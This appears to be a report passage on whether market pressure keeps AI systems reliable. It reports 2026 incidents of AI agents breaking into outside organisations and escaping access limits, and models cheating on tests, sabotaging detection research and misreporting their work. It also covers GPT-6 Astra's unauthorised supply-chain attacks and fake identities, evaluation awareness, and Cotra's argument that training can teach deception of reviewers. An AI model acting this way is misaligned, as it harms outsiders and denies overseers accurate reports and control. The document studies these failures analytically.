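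The morning after the fix was announced, users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to reports cited by Taylor Wessing (2026). In October, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that the company had added further restrictions to the separate Grok app in Britain, covering pornographic content and sexually explicit conversations with chatbot companions.

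By then, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. A fine would not compensate the people in the images, who would have to bring their own cases. In January the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued over images of herself and alleged negligence.

Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks emphasize nonconsensual sexual images less than some other dangers. The framework xAI had published covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company can therefore prepare for catastrophes and still neglect a common harm that its customers do not suffer.

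### When agents attacked outsiders

In the most prominent agent incidents of 2026, companies were testing their own models and the victims were outsiders. No customer had asked for the behaviour, and the companies had no deployer to share the blame with.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore had to start dealing with the attack before OpenAI knew its agents had caused it. METR, which reviewed the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

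On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted costly delays. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

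These measures did not end the problem. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

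Customers were not obviously forcing either company to do this, since OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing. Fear of regulation may have mattered more. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. That was too late to have caused the August pause, but OpenAI could have expected an investigation like it. OpenAI's managers may also have worried about losing control of their own systems.

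The companies had a commercial motive as well. An agent that attacks a stranger's computers might also attack its own customer's, so a business considering GPT-6.1 Astra has its own reasons to want an agent that stays within its authorised limits. Outsiders therefore benefit from research that protects customers, as the people with leaked addresses did when the retailer wanted to save staff time. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no such protection, because Grok was doing what its users wanted.

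### Would reputation protect less visible victims?

Hugging Face was in an unusually good position to get a response because it had engineers who could investigate an attack and was well known across the industry. OpenAI could also examine what its own agents had done. A small company might never notice a similar intrusion, or might blame it on ordinary criminals.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that reputation can protect outsiders, since the company reported harm that the public did not know about. But it did so two weeks after Hugging Face reported its own break-in, when journalists and politicians were already interested in such incidents. Anthropic may also have expected the harm to become public anyway, or its managers may have thought that the victims and the public deserved to know. We can't tell from this one case whether it would have disclosed as much if such incidents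 had been getting less attention.

Tracing harm will probably be harder when customers run the agents. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent damages a small supplier's database. The supplier may not know which model the retailer uses, the retailer may not know why the agent did it, and the provider may never hear about the damage. Each company's reputation would survive, and none of them would have much reason to pay for research into the cause.

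Rules on reporting incidents can make companies more careful even if the law on damages stays the same. In the address example, if two victims in three could find out where the leak came from, instead of one in three, companies would bear 40% of the victims' losses, and leaks would fall from 50 a month to 38. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers serious incidents, and a Californian law, SB 53, also sets reporting requirements, but Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to judge their effects.

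## Does reliability today carry over to later and more capable systems?

Good behaviour in today's products carries over only partly to new jobs and more capable models. Buyers can watch a model in the jobs they give it now, but a later job may present situations nobody tested. Training may have taught the model to produce work that passes checks even when it is wrong. A more capable successor may also do damage that the earlier model lacked the skill to do. Researchers found evidence of all three problems in 2025 and 2026, though most of it comes from tests and simulations.

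Suppose the retailer likes its refund agent and asks the same vendor for an agent to run its purchasing, with authority to sign contracts and pay suppliers. The refund agent's record covers only short conversations with shoppers, with no negotiations, tasks that last for weeks or access to a bank account. The vendor may also have replaced the underlying model by the time the retailer starts using the new agent.

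### Situations that testing left out

Developers sometimes miss failures that look obvious afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Microsoft evidently did not expect people to talk to its Bing chatbot for more than a few turns, so the chatbot's hostile replies in long conversations came as a surprise. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before users found that it drew them inaccurately.

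These two cases support the market argument fairly well. Users published the results within days, both companies restricted their products, and neither product did work where a mistake could cause great harm. Faults are harder to find when users cannot easily watch the new situation.

Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the study's own code, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage their work on detecting cheating.

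The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on people's preferences between answers to chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A retailer that judged this model by talking to it would have found little wrong and might have given it the purchasing job.

The study shows that this gap can arise, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that were open to it. They also found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, doing safety training on more varied tasks, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the habit didn't spread into sabotage.

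Programmers would pay to avoid the cheating anyway, and in this experiment preventing it would also have prevented sabotage that a customer might never have noticed. This is some of the best evidence that research on visible faults can prevent hidden ones. The benefit depends on the company removing the cause of the cheating, because the chat-style training improved what a customer would see but left some of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

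Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and test results, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When training rewards what looks right

A software company that tests an AI agent's code before using it can still be misled if the agent finds ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

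When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR's estimate of the task length at which Sol succeeds half the time depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

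| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The amount of cheating may also partly reflect the tests, because METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect it. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

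A buyer who compares models by their scores could end up paying more for a model that cheats. The vendor loses business if the buyer notices, which gives it a reason to fix the cheating. But that reason extends only to clumsy cheating if that is all the buyer notices.

Models can also behave differently when they notice signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

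After this training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo and OpenAI altered the reasoning to find out whether this affected the models' behavior. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning identified the situation as a test and more often when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement, in which case that part might disappear in ordinary use.

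Evaluation awareness also rose during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to make a model more capable, so a developer can increase it without trying to change how the model behaves in tests. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether this awareness affects its behavior, because the model may mention a test without acting on the thought, or respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

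Tests that don't look like tests are difficult to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A retailer can pilot an agent with real shoppers and real orders, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested than a laboratory would. But the pilot shows only how the agent handles the jobs the retailer is willing to risk, and the retailer won't give an untested agent its whole purchasing budget.

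### New abilities bring new failures

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI planted no route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after METR's evaluation of Sol. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

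The time and cost of a typical successful run also fell quickly, from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results don't show that the models could break into any well-protected company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network was small, and no human defenders were watching it. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, a company that used Sol to check whether an agent could break into a network like this would have got a reassuring answer that was wrong for the next model.

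Skill alone doesn't cause an accident if a model stays within its instructions. In September 2026 AISI published simulations that tested whether OpenAI's models would do so during a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it slipped malicious code into software that other people rely on. None of these attacks was part of the task:

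| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission beforehand, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

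The increase may partly reflect greater skill. Sol may have started many attacks that it couldn't finish, and a count of completed attacks would leave those out. This hardly matters to someone who depends on the software, because a model with the same tendency to attack is more dangerous when it is better at attacking.

OpenAI's tests ranked the same two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right, since the two organisations tested different situations. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figure might have thought the problem was solved.

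AISI's figures are not estimates of what customers would experience. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and it named the models' possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. That awareness could bias the result in either direction, since a model might behave better if it thinks it is being tested, or attack more freely if it thinks nothing in the simulation is real.

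AISI designed these simulations using information from earlier incidents. It thinks the approach can find many related failures, but warned that testers need to spot failures no earlier model has shown, and called this an urgent open question. Customer demand helps little with that problem, because customers cannot complain about a kind of failure that has not happened yet.

### Would misbehaving systems lose their jobs early?

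Narayanan and Kapoor would answer much of this with their argument about gradual adoption, in which a system has to do small jobs reliably before it gets large ones. The retailer might let its purchasing agent suggest orders for a few months, then place small ones, and only then sign contracts.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call deception by systems that behave well until they gain power "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that defenders have several advantages, since a developer can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add protections outside the model. They also doubt that training an agent to maximise one score over a long period would produce a dangerous system. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the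 race. They think such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended work.

Staged adoption, in which a retailer starts an agent on small orders and moves it to larger ones if it does well, is sensible and would catch many faults. But the agent's record is evidence about a particular model. If the vendor upgrades the model after six months of good work, the retailer is trusting the new model with large orders because of the old model's record. The retailer could go back to small orders after each upgrade, but this would be expensive, and competitors that skipped it would get the benefits of the upgrade sooner.

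A model can also get access to powerful tools before any customer could decide whether it deserves more responsibility. In the incidents of 2026, agents attacked outsiders while companies were training or testing them, and AISI had a similar incident during its own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, see risks as arising mainly from deployment rather than development.

Ajeya Cotra raised a deeper objection in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company training a very capable model on many kinds of tasks and rewarding it for results that people rate highly. When people rate a false but pleasing result above an honest one, training favours the false result. The more the model has learned about how people judge its work, the better it can exploit their mistakes.

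When a company catches its model deceiving someone, it can penalise that behaviour in training. This could make the model honest, or it could teach the model to deceive people only when they are unlikely to find out. Both outcomes remove the failures the company can see, so its next round of tests may not distinguish between them.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent fails to do part of a job and can either admit this or claim success. In training, an admission scores 0, a false claim that reviewers believe scores 1, and one that they catch scores −4. Half the failures concern prices, where reviewers catch 75% of false claims. The other half concern how carefully the agent compared suppliers, where they catch 5%. An agent that always claimed success would average −1, so training would discourage that policy. But false claims about comparing suppliers would average 0.75.

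Training would therefore favour an agent that admitted mistakes about prices but made false claims about suppliers. For every 100 failures, reviewers would catch only two or three false claims, compared with 40 from an agent that always claimed success. The retailer would see a large improvement, yet the agent would still make 50 false claims. For training to discourage false claims about suppliers, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points, or reviewers would have to get better at checking supplier comparisons.

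Cotra's conclusion depends on her assumption that companies race to develop powerful AI and use only the most obvious safety measures. She argued that takeover was likely unless they took specific countermeasures, but she didn't claim that such countermeasures were impossible. Anthropic's results suggest that some may work, since more varied safety training reduced misbehaviour in agent tasks as well as in chat. No one has shown that a commercial model has hidden a dangerous aim through both testing and use.

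METR takes concerns like Cotra's seriously but does not conclude that current models hide such aims. It found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because such visible faults suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its models' internal use, sharing incidents, and not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since such penalties could teach them to conceal their intentions. But METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

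A buyer would naturally see the same change as an improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's process works when a system makes the same mistakes in small jobs as in large ones. But Cotra describes a system that has learned which mistakes people notice, and such a system would do well enough in small jobs to be given larger ones.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without permission, sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and described what it had done less reliably.

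Some of this may come from giving customers the persistence they pay for. The model had become less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often before finishing a task, but it also disregarded customers' instructions more often. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it inside its permitted scope.

Customers are still a plausible reason for the cancellation. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain's statement that OpenAI holds the models it releases to users to a particularly high standard. The company had planned to put this one in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. Nobody had bought the model yet, so OpenAI would have been acting on what it expected customers to reject. Under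 the market argument, a company that values its reputation should behave this way.

Governments were also putting pressure on OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) describes the company's apology for hacking Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. If OpenAI had knowingly released a model that exceeds its authority, the release would have strengthened his case.

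OpenAI also had reason to fear another incident, since it was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In describing Astra's safeguards, OpenAI treats both unauthorised action by the model and misuse by malicious people as routes to severe harm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent behind September's training pause was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the shelved model's faults could have led to a similar incident.

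Customer demand explains the cancelled release better than it explains the training pause, because most customers were not directly affected by what OpenAI's models did during training. The cancellation fits all three explanations. An agent that exceeds its authority can anger a customer, attract a lawsuit and break into a stranger's computer, so a company worried about any one of these would have reason to cancel its release.

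The restraint was brief. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about two to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due to reach customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while the two companies were competing hard for business customers.

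OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by describing better slides, spreadsheets and code, and lower costs. The new model was the company's first public model to reach its "high" risk level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that, in response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

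The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor on faults that show up in testing, since OpenAI found the problem and gave up an important launch. It doesn't resolve Cotra's concern, because a model that kept within its limits during the tests and exceeded them later would have passed. Whether reliability carries over to later systems also depends heavily on how OpenAI corrected the fault. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline, which is more promising than penalising the violations it happened to catch.

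### When does trial and error work?

Trial and error works when people can see a failure, survive it and correct its cause before it does much more harm. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, which many people think automation contributed to, met all three conditions. Prices collapsed in public and mostly recovered the same day, and regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of how society can respond to a new risk from automation.

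A buyer can reduce the damage from failures without predicting them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI systems only the access they need and making their actions reversible. The retailer could limit its purchasing agent to orders of $5,000 and delay each payment by a day. These limits would help even if the agent had learned to behave well only when someone was checking, as long as it couldn't get around them. AISI's hacking tests are a reason to doubt that limits that work on one model will still work on its successor.

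There can be little time to correct a failure. In the September incident at OpenAI, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. A retailer's purchasing agent that placed ten $5,000 orders an hour would spend more than $130,000 over the same total time. The retailer could cancel most of those orders, but it could not undo a leak of customers' addresses or recall malicious code that other companies had already installed.

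Fixing faults also has to keep up with new releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra was first released, so a retailer that began a three-month trial of the older model that day would still have been testing it when the new one came out. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. A fault that takes a year to appear could persist through several generations of models before anyone looked for its cause.

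Visibility is the condition that buyers can do least about. According to METR, conventional pre-release tests cannot distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has become better at avoiding the monitors. Checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a retailer is unlikely to get however much it pays for its agent.
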